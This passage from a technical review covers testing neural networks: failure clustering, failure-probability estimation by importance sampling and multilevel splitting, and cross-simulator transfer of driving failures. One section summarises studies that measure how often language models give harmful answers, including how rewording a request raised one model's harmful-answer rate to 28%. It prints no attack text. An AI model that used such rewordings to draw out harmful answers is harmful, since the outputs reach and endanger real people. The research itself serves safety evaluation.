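S is a set of images, and each row of V holds the features of one image. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that these rows span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), closer to the first image's, the determinant falls to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. For two identical images, it is zero. The measure depends only on the images, so a tester can use it before running the network or labelling anything.

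To estimate the number of faults, they clustered each network's failures on the training and test images. They added the correct and predicted classes to the 512 features from VGG-16 and tried more than 500 settings per network. The table leaves out the training failures.

| Dataset and network | Failing test images | Treated as noise | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
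| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-4 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

The SVHN network had the most failing test images, but both CIFAR-10 networks had more clusters. Ranking networks by failures can therefore give a different order from ranking them by estimated faults.

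For each network, the researchers then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes. Sets with higher geometric diversity contained failures from more clusters, and the correlation was significant in all 30 combinations of network and size. For the coverage criteria, only 18 of the 210 correlations were positive and significant.

The relationship is consistent but weak. Most of the correlations were around 0.3, so diversity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in the ranking of test sets by number of clusters. The relationship may also be partly circular, because both measures used features from VGG-16. A set that is spread out in those features will tend to reach more clusters in them, whatever caused the failures. To check this, the researchers clustered all the test images for two networks, including those classified correctly. Sets that covered more of these general clusters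 did not contain more fault clusters. This weakens the objection, but using a different feature extractor for each measure would be a better test.

Later work uses the fault estimate to evaluate test selection. *DeepGD* (2023) selects test images for uncertainty and geometric diversity, then measures how many clusters the selection covers. *CAFD* and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* also count clusters as faults. Any bias in the clustering could therefore affect several comparisons in the same direction.

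### Checking clusters against known causes

Attaoui, Fahmy and their colleagues developed two tools for grouping a network's failures. The first, HUDD, works backwards from the output for each failing image to calculate how much each neuron contributed, which gives a heatmap for every layer. It then clusters images with similar heatmaps at each layer and picks the layer with the tightest clusters. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) reports 14 to 20 clusters for five networks and 71 for a sixth. Inspecting five images per cluster would mean looking at 70 to 100 images for each of the first five networks.

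The second tool, SAFE, uses features from VGG-16 instead. According to *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), this saves time and memory, and engineers do not have to build heatmap generation into the network they are testing.

Neither tool can show by itself that its clusters match real causes. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) tested this by creating failures with known causes. The researchers took images that a network handled correctly and blurred them, darkened them, added noise or covered part of a face until the network failed. They did this for six networks for cars, such as one that detects drowsy drivers, and got 29 combinations of network and cause. They then mixed these images with ordinary failures and ran 99 versions of the clustering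 procedure.

A cluster's purity is the share of its images that have its most common cause. A cause counted as covered if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster. For example, a cluster of 18 blurred images and 2 dark ones has a purity of 90% and covers blur. The table gives five of the eight versions that did best on purity or coverage.

| Features, reduction, clustering | Clusters | Causes covered, out of 29 | Clusters per covered cause |
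|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, UMAP, K-means | 18 | 15 | 1.2 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, K-means | 24 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Inception-V3, UMAP, DBSCAN | 161 | 29 | 5.6 |
| VGG-16, UMAP, DBSCAN | 174 | 28 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-50, none, HDBSCAN | 284 | 24 | 11.8 |

For the same 29 causes, the number of clusters ranged from 18 to 284. The recommended version, which uses VGG-16 and DBSCAN, had an average purity of 94.3%, so its clusters are good places to look for causes. But counting each of its clusters as a fault would have overestimated the number of causes sixfold. Attaoui and colleagues consider the extra clusters harmless because an engineer can quickly view each one as an animation. This is reasonable for inspection, but it doesn't help a researcher comparing how many faults two generators found.

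The choice of features also affected which causes the clusters could reveal. Heatmaps show which parts of an image mattered to the network, so they worked poorly for causes that affect the whole image. Two blurred faces could end up in different clusters if one had a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes. Training the feature extractor further on ordinary images from the task made the clusters less pure, probably because the extractor then ignored the changes that had caused the failures.

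Rare causes were harder to find. When a cause accounted for less than 18% of the failing images, the recommended version covered it 85% of the time, compared with 100% for more common causes. None of the versions did well on causes that accounted for less than 5%. Density clustering can treat a few isolated failures as noise, and these may include a rare but dangerous case, such as the wheelchair user. Aghababaeyan and colleagues deleted the failures treated as noise and acknowledge that their count therefore underestimates the number of faults.

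### Checking clusters by retraining

Naturally occurring failures have no known cause to check against, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether one repair fixed a whole cluster. For each of the ten largest clusters from each of the two CIFAR-10 networks, they retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of the cluster's images, then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

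The 12-layer network correctly classified an average of about 65% of the held-out images from the same cluster and 28% of the images from other clusters. (The paper gives the first figure as 66.64%, but its ten results average 64.64%.) For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 30%. The original networks had misclassified all these images.

This is better evidence than a high silhouette index because it shows that images in a cluster tend to respond to the same repair, but it doesn't show that each cluster is a separate fault. Retraining a network changes which images it gets wrong even when the data stay the same, so some of the 28% and 30% may not be due to the added images. Retraining without those images would have shown the size of this effect.

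The difference between the clusters could also come from the labels. The clustering used the correct and predicted classes, so a cluster may consist mostly of cats misclassified as dogs. Adding more cats to the training data could make the network predict "cat" more often, which would fix many of the held-out images whatever caused the original errors. A stronger test would be to retrain on an equally large random group of cats misclassified as dogs and check whether retraining on the cluster fixes more of the held-out images.

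### Whether clusters show that failures are concentrated

When inputs are generated, a few dense clusters of failures may reflect how the generator works rather than where the network's failures are concentrated. Suppose a generator starts from 0.505 and 0.525 and makes only tiny changes. Its failing inputs will form two clusters, although both lie in the one-number network's failure region between 0.50 and 0.53. Similarly, a mutation rule that darkens photographs could produce a cluster of dark failures for almost any network.

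Groups of failing inputs may reflect what the generator tends to make rather than distinct failures of the network. A tester can check for this by repeating the search with new seeds and different mutation rules, and by clustering the inputs that the network handled correctly. If those inputs form the same groups as the failures, the groups probably come from the generator.

Even with ordinary test images, a large cluster may only mean that such images are common. If a network fails on 200 of 10,000 daytime photographs and 50 of 500 taken at night, the daytime failures may form the larger cluster, but the failure rate is 2% by day and 10% at night. *TopoMap* (2025) helps with this because it groups all available test inputs by their features and checks whether a group exposes deliberately damaged networks more often than a random selection of the same size.

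The data from Attaoui and colleagues allow a more direct test of whether failures lie near the intended boundary. One of their networks sorts computer-generated images of eyes into eight gaze directions. The simulator records the exact gaze angle, and the correct label changes every 45 degrees. Of the 5,371 test images the network got wrong, 4,766 (89%) were near one of these label changes. "Near" appears to mean within about 11 degrees, which would include half of all images if the angles were evenly spread. In that case, the network failed about eight times as often near a label change as elsewhere.

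This supports testing near the boundary, at least for this task, and it doesn't depend on clustering. But eyes on either side of a limit can look almost identical and still have different labels, so a person would probably make many of the same mistakes.

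## Finding failures compared with estimating their probability

A network's failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution makes it fail. For a system in use, the relevant distribution is that of the inputs it receives in operation. The probability depends on how often failing inputs come up, so a tester cannot work it out from a count of the network's faults alone, even an accurate one. The test generators described so far can prove that failures exist, which takes only one confirmed example, but estimating how often failures will occur takes a different kind of test.

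### Why 500 failures give no failure rate

Suppose a search on the one-number network returns 500 failing inputs from its two failure regions, 0.50 to 0.53 and 0.80 to 0.82. If all inputs from 0 to 1 are equally common in use, the network fails on 5% of them. If 99% of the inputs in use are below 0.4 and the rest are spread evenly from 0.4 to 1, it fails on less than 0.1%. The search would return the same 500 failures in both cases.

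Dividing the 500 failures by the number of inputs the search generated doesn't estimate the probability of failure, because the search favoured inputs close to failure. The failure shares on feature maps have the same problem. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds that a search that ignores operational use may use much of its budget finding failures that are unrealistic or that users will hardly ever meet.

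### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Tests drawn at random from the operational distribution do give information about the rate, even if none of them fails. As with an agent's episodes, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure probability. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

A network with a failure probability of 0.0998% has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. A network that fails more often has a smaller chance, so a tester who sees 3,000 passes can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 raises this limit to about 0.16%. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

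The bound holds only if the tests are independent, come from the distribution of inputs the system will receive, and have known correct answers. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive are much weaker evidence than 3,000 frames from different days, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

The bound also gives little information about rare groups. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, and the classifier misses half of them but nobody else. Its overall failure probability is 0.05%, so it would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

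### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs fewer tests because it draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use, q(x) its probability in the tests, and fail(x) 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

failure probability = Σ p(x) × fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

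The last sum is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x) over inputs drawn from q. The tester therefore weights each failure by p(x) / q(x), adds up the weights and divides by the number of tests. For continuous inputs, p and q are probability densities and the sums become integrals.

Suppose all inputs to the one-number network are equally common in use, but a tester runs 1,000 tests and puts half of them between 0.45 and 0.55. The table shows the expected results.

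| Range | Tests | Failures | Weight per failure | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 500 | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Everywhere else | 500 | 11 | 1.8 | 20 |

The unweighted failure rate is 16%. The weighted one is 50 / 1,000, or 5%, which is correct.

The tests must be able to reach every failure that can occur in use. If all 1,000 tests were between 0.45 and 0.55, the estimate would be about 3%, and the results would not show that a region was missing. Testing a region very rarely is little better. If, on average, only one test in 1,000 fell outside that range, about 98% of such experiments would give an estimate near 3%. The others would hit the isolated failure region, where each failure has a weight of 900, and give an estimate above 90%. Almost every individual estimate would be wrong, although the method is unbiased because the average over all experiments would still be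 5%.

The best possible q draws only failures, each in proportion to how common it is in use. Every weight then equals the failure probability, so one test would give the exact answer. A tester would need to know that probability already to construct this q, but can try to approximate q.

The archive of an evolutionary search doesn't provide p(x) or q(x), the two quantities in the weight. Nobody can calculate q(x), the chance that DeepJanus would return a particular image after 4,000 generations of mutation and selection, and its archive deliberately leaves out inputs that resemble those already found. There is also usually no formula for p(x), the probability of encountering a particular photograph.

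Some searches for failures can be adapted to estimate their probability. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that any method for finding failures can be used for importance sampling if the ratio p(x) / q(x) can be computed, where p(x) is the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) is the probability that the search samples it. They rebuilt an attack on language models as a random walk that visits inputs in known proportions.

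### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting does not require a formula for q(x). It breaks a rare failure down into a series of more common events, using a score s(x) that rises as the system gets closer to failing and reaches 0 when it fails. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1))

A typical run works as follows:

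1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the operational distribution and score them.
2. Set the threshold so that a tenth of the inputs are above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the inputs as common, relative to each other, as they are in use.
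5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until at least a tenth of the inputs fail, then multiply the shares from all the levels.

The table shows an invented run on a digit classifier. The score is the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the correct class.

| Level | Threshold | Inputs above it | Running estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | −6 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
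| 3 | −4.5 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | −3 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With 10,000 random tests, there would have been only a 1% chance of seeing even one failure.

Most of the network runs happen in step 4. With 1,000 changes per copy, each new level takes ten million runs, so this example takes about 50 million. At a failure probability of one in a million, the same number of random tests would find about 50 failures and give a usable estimate, so splitting saves only a modest number of runs. At one in a trillion, the number of runs roughly doubles for splitting, which needs twelve levels, but grows a millionfold for random testing.

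Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had written 500 properties that the network should satisfy. They had used formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a range, to show that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Random testing with ten billion inputs per property missed the 8 rarest. The two methods gave matching probability estimates for the more common violations, but a typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with random testing.

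The method's estimates also agreed with those from random testing on image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. Webb and colleagues drew their inputs uniformly from a permitted range, such as all images within a certain distance of a test image, so the results are failure probabilities for those ranges and not for the inputs a system would receive in use.

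They also describe several ways in which the method can go wrong:

- Keeping too large a share of the inputs at each level biased the estimates, and a tenth worked best.
- With too few random changes, the copies stay too similar to each other. Images needed more changes than the six-number inputs to give accurate results.
- If no failure exists, the threshold never reaches 0. The algorithm therefore stops once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and returns zero, which means only that any failures are rarer than that.
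- An attacker needs only one failing input, and splitting may miss it if it is rare enough.

Splitting could also miss an isolated failure region if the score does not rise as inputs approach it. The surviving copies gather where scores are already high, and if that is around one failure region, there may be no copies left to find another.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes splitting as a way to approximate the best importance sampling distribution without writing down a formula for it. According to the survey, splitting scales better to inputs with many dimensions, and researchers have used it to estimate failure probabilities for driving policies.

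### When distance to the boundary gives a probability

A boundary search measures distances, and in one special case a distance can be converted into a failure probability. Suppose the boundary is flat and every input value receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary affects whether the input crosses it, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. For an input at distance d from the boundary,

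error rate = Φ(−d / σ), so d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use this formula to explain why image classifiers have errors so close to ordinary images. If σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise typically has a length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

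| Error rate in noise, σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.48 |

Making errors 10,000 times rarer, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance to the decision boundary. Small mistakes in measuring that distance therefore cause large mistakes in the estimated probability of an error.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they compared the noise level that caused 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. For most images, this distance was close to the formula's prediction. For one wrong class of a panda photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.25, and the attack found an error at 0.19.

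In high dimensions, even a slight curve can break the relation. Suppose the nearest error is 0.23 away and the boundary is part of a sphere with a radius of 100. This boundary is nearly flat, because the space of CIFAR-10 images measures only 55 from corner to corner. Noise of length 5.5 mostly moves the image sideways, and over that distance the boundary bends by about 5.5² / (2 × 100), or 0.15. A flat boundary would give an error rate of 1%. If the boundary bends towards the image, the noise has to move the image only 0.08 towards the boundary, and the error rate is about 21%. If it bends away, the noise has to move the image 0.39, and the rate is about 0.006%. Most real images fit the formula, which suggests that bends in different directions largely cancel out.

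Ford and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained on attacked images was more robust to small changes but no more accurate in noise. They attribute this to its decision boundary being far from flat. Among their CIFAR-10 classifiers, the one trained on attacked images also departed most from the formula that assumes a flat boundary.

A weaker relation holds for failure regions of any shape. If a given share of the noisy copies fail, at least half of all the noisy copies are within the formula's distance of a failure. The reverse is false, so a boundary pair close to a seed is poor evidence that failures are common. The nearest failure could belong to a region so small that noise almost never hits it. Even an accurate error rate in noise covers only a kind of change that may be rare in use, and it does not measure how the network handles pedestrians in wheelchairs.

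### Weighting local failure rates by use

To estimate a failure probability in use, testers can divide the inputs into cells, measure the failure rate in each and weight it by how common the cell is. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write this as

λ = Σ Op_i × λ_i

where λ is the probability that the classifier gets the next input wrong, Op_i is the probability that this input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the failure rate in that cell. The table applies the formula to an invented pedestrian classifier in two towns.

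| Light | Failure rate | Share of inputs, town A | Contribution | Share of inputs, town B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Dusk | 1% | 8% | 0.08% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Night | 10% | 2% | 0.20% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All | | 100% | 0.37% | 100% | 2.17% |

The same network fails almost six times as often in town B as in town A, but a search that finds its night-time failures would return the same images for both towns.

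Zhao and colleagues use much smaller cells, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer. In their main example, each input is a point in a square, which they divide into a 250 by 250 grid of cells. They use existing data to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell, and random inputs from within the cell to estimate its failure rate. They also estimate the uncertainty of both quantities, which gives an upper limit on λ at a chosen confidence level.

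Cells that contain data with different correct answers lie across the intended boundary. Zhao and colleagues cautiously count these as failing completely. They are less cautious with cells that contain no data, where they take the network's most common answer as correct, assuming that the network does better than chance there. If the isolated failure region between 0.80 and 0.82 held no data, this rule would label it "low" and record no failures.

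The method also assumes that the existing data represent future use, but developers often collect training data with equal numbers from each class. Images have too many pixels to divide up in this way, so a tester would have to define cells by a few features, and the inputs in a cell might then have different correct answers.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models make some of these calculations easier because they assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) they produce. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a complete answer, so a tester with access to the models can compute both p(x) and q(x).

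Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted them to match the original model's probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random testing. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

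Testing each request once badly underestimates how many requests will lead to failures in use. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The wording of a request also affected the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million, but one of 25 rewordings raised it to 28%. The lower figure is less certain because it is far too small to check with 10,000 random samples. The estimates also depend on the language model used to classify answers as harmful.

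Wu and Hilton made the input random instead of the answer, and estimated how often very small language models would choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, so random testing would usually find no examples. Importance sampling gave the best estimates. The next best method splits the activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which gives over four billion combinations. This can work even if no run produces the rare output, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true.

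Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to the model's activations. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than recombination on two of three models and tied on the third. Recombination did better when underestimates counted much more, as they might in a safety assessment. Parulekar and Liu warn that some of the activations their search reaches may not correspond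 to any real text.

Two other approaches are further from practical use. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples complete answers with a random walk. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates probabilities without sampling, and its advantage over random testing grows as the probabilities get smaller, but only for networks with random weights.

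Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how a model will behave when it receives many more requests than its developers tested. They measure the probability of a harmful output for each test request and look at how the highest values grow with the number of requests. They define Q(n) as the value that one request in n exceeds, and assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if Q is 10⁻⁶ for n = 100 and 10⁻⁴ for n = 1,000, then −log Q has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.7), or about 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 10^(−1.8), or about 1.7%, for 100,000.

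The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of failure among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that a determined attacker would break.

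### What ISO 21448 asks about the remaining risk

According to Riccio and Tonella's summary of ISO 21448, the standard behind the DeepJanus quality check, engineers should identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. The standard therefore involves both finding failures and estimating their probability. A boundary search can show that unsafe situations exist, but not how plausible they are.

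Suppose a manufacturer decides that its car may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. A search shows that the car often misses wheelchair users at night, and further tests put the failure rate in that situation at 30%. If one pedestrian in 50,000 is a wheelchair user at night, this weakness alone causes six misses per million pedestrians, or 60% of the ten allowed. Weighting the failure rate by how often the situation occurs is the right method here because the situation is known and its frequency is measurable.

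If failures within a known situation are too rare for random testing, importance sampling or multilevel splitting can estimate their rate in a simulator. But both methods assign zero probability to anything the simulator cannot produce. Evidence about situations nobody has thought of has to come from real use, where the zero-failure bound requires about 300,000 independent encounters with pedestrians without a miss.

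## Whether a boundary found by one generator holds for others

A test generator, like a simulator, can give evidence only about situations it can produce. Two generators can therefore report different boundaries for the same network without either being wrong. A tester who has used only one needs to know how much of the result would change with another.

### What a generator can reach

A generator is a function g that turns a list of adjustable quantities, θ, into an input g(θ). If F is the set of all inputs on which the network fails, the generator can find only the failures in

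F ∩ {g(θ) : θ is a permitted setting}

SINVAD generates each handwritten digit from a code of 400 numbers, so its images form at most a 400-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. DLFuzz changes the pixels directly and could in principle produce any image, but it stays close to its seed images.

Suppose three quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1, determine a photograph of a pedestrian: darkness, rain and distance. The classifier fails whenever their values lie within 0.2 of the point (0.8, 0.5, 0.5), so its failure region is a ball. Each of three generators varies two of the quantities and holds the third constant, which restricts it to a plane. A plane at distance h from the centre of a ball of radius r cuts out a disc of radius √(r² − h²).

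| Generator | Varies | Holds constant | h | Failures it can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | darkness, rain | distance at 0.6 | 0.1 | disc of radius 0.17 |
| B | rain, distance | darkness at 0.3 | 0.5 | none |
| C | darkness, distance | rain at 0.5 | 0 | disc of radius 0.2 |

Generator B could test every point in its plane and still find no failures. Generators A and C find the same failure region but share almost no inputs, because their planes meet only along a line. Counting shared inputs would wrongly suggest that they found different failures.

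A plane can also show the wrong number of regions. If the failure region were shaped like a horseshoe, a plane through both arms would show it as two separate regions.

### Three ways a result could carry over

A result from one generator could hold more widely in three senses, and each needs a different experiment:

1. **The same inputs fail when another generator makes them.** A network gives the same output for identical pixels wherever they came from. The useful test is therefore to take the first generator's failing images, find the closest match that the second can make for each, and see whether the network fails on those too.
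2. **The same features predict failure.** If a network misreads thin, broken fives made by bending pen strokes, it may also misread thin, broken fives from a latent space. To check, a tester would compare failure rates for such fives and for other fives, all from the second generator.
3. **The same settings fail elsewhere.** A tester would rerun a failing road in another simulator or build it for a real car, and do the same with roads that passed.

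Features of an image can predict failure even if most individual failures do not recur with another generator. For example, a network might misread 40% of thin, broken fives and 2% of other fives from either generator, even if the images it misreads from one do not match those it misreads from the other.

### Comparing generators on the same network

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared SINVAD, DeepHunter, DeepFault and AdvGAN on one network per dataset. DeepFault alters images to activate the neurons it most associates with errors, and AdvGAN trains a generative model to produce changes that fool the network. For each dataset, all four generators started from the same 1,000 correctly classified images.

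In the table, the percentage is the share of seeds for which the tool found at least one misclassified image. The second number is the average size of the tool's changes, which can be compared only within a dataset.

| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71%, 2.5 | 72%, 4.5 | 34%, 12.3 |
| DeepFault | 1%, 0.1 | 90%, 7.9 | 43%, 5.8 |
| AdvGAN | 99%, 3.8 | 84%, 5.3 | 32%, 1.3 |
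| SINVAD | 89%, 9.4 | 52%, 28.8 | 100%, – |

DeepFault did worst on MNIST and best on CIFAR-10. The digit classifier would have seemed very robust to someone who tested it only with DeepFault, but very fragile to someone who used AdvGAN. SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet is misleading because it produced invalid images, some of them plain black.

The size of the changes probably explains much of this. If we leave out SINVAD, the tools that made larger changes found failures for more seeds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This pattern does not hold on ImageNet.

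These percentages do not show whether the tools found the same failures. On CIFAR-10, AdvGAN succeeded on 83.8% of the seeds and SINVAD on 52.3%, so both succeeded on between 36% and 52% of them. If their successes were independent, the overlap would be about 44%. Results for each seed would give the true figure, but the two tools could still have found unrelated failures from the same seed.

Other comparisons have the same gap. *DiffGAN* (2024) presents a tool that searches a generative model's latent space for images on which two networks disagree. Given equal time on the same pairs of networks, it found on average four times as many such images as DRfuzz, an older tool that transforms existing images. The paper attributes this to the wider range of images in the latent space, which supports the idea that the range of images a generator can produce affects what it finds. But the higher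 count doesn't show that the new tool found the same disagreements as DRfuzz, and it may have missed most of them.

*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) uses measures such as the number of failures, the share of seeds that led to a failure, and the number of different wrong classes. Two generators could score the same on all of these without finding any of the same failures.

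No paper since mid-2024 appears to directly test whether one generator's failures recur when another generator makes the inputs. Some of the data needed to test this for features may already exist. Zohdinasab placed inputs from DeepHyperion, DeepJanus and DLFuzz on the same feature maps. Her counts of failing cells do not show whether the tools reached the same cells, but the maps could.

### Running the same roads in other simulators

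The evidence on whether failures carry over between driving simulators is much better. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call "digital siblings", to predict where a car would fail in a third, Donkey. Donkey is a digital twin, a simulator that models one particular vehicle, in this case a real 1:16-scale electric car. They tested their predictions in the twin, not on the physical car.

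They ran DeepHyperion separately in BeamNG and Udacity, which gave 10,260 tests in total, and then reran each simulator's roads in the other. They grouped the roads into cells by number of turns and sharpest curve, and multiplied each cell's failure rates in the two simulators. A cell therefore scores high only if the car often fails there in both. For example, roads with three turns and a sharpest curvature of 0.25 caused failures in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so their combined score was zero, which matched the twin, where the car did not fail on them.

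The table shows how well each set of scores correlated with the failure shares in the twin. The researchers trained three network designs on ordinary simulator images and again on images that a generative model had made to look like photographs.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, simulated | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
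| Epoch, simulated | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Dave-2, photo-like | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Combining the simulators gave the best correlation in four of the six cases, usually by a small margin. Every correlation is positive, which matters more for whether boundaries carry over. The number of turns and the sharpest curve give some indication of where the car will fail in a simulator that the search never used. But a correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation between cells, and one of 0.45 for about a fifth.

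The study also made agreement more likely by training each network on images from all three simulators. DeepHyperion generated all the roads, so the results do not show whether the same features would predict failure on roads from another generator.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco came closer to a held-out test in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025). Their tool, MultiSim, runs each road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which the two agree. Afterwards, they reran a sample of the failing roads five times in a third simulator and confirmed a failure only if the car left its lane every time. They did this for three lane-keeping networks and all three pairs of simulators.

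On average, the third simulator confirmed 70% of MultiSim's failures and 65% of those from digital siblings. For searches that used only one simulator, the rate was 47%, but a failure counted only if it recurred in both of the other simulators. If each of the two had independently confirmed 69% of the failures, about 47% would have recurred in both, so the stricter check could explain the whole difference between 70% and 47%.

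The rates behind the averages also vary widely by network and simulator pair. With Dave-2, 99% of the failures found in both BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity, but only 55% of those found in both BeamNG and Udacity recurred in Donkey. With another network, TCP, only 25% of the failures found in both BeamNG and Donkey recurred in Udacity. Finding a failure in two simulators therefore does not reliably predict that it will recur in a third.

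Requiring five failures out of five may make the rates look too low. A road on which the car fails 90% of the time would meet this requirement only 59% of the time. On the other hand, Sorokin and colleagues reran only roads on which the car had failed. If the car also usually failed in Udacity on similar roads where it had succeeded in the first two simulators, even a rate of 99% would mean little. In a preliminary check, none of the networks failed in any simulator on 16 types of gentler road, so the car does not fail on every road in Udacity. But the roads that a failure search returns are probably much harder than those.

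All three simulators used the same sunny scenery and the same kind of road description, ten numbers that give the angles and lengths of five segments. A failure that occurs in all three is unlikely to be a quirk of one physics engine, but it could still be specific to roads built this way.

Agreement may be lower when simulators are less carefully matched. Biagiola and colleagues report that Borg and colleagues found low agreement between two industrial simulators on tests of a pedestrian detection system.

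### From a digital twin to a physical car

Biagiola and colleagues used the twin as a stand-in for the real car partly because steering angles in the two are statistically indistinguishable. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, confirmed this for normal driving but found that lane position and the network's uncertainty differed between the two. Similar steering therefore does not establish that the real car will fail in the same situations as the twin.

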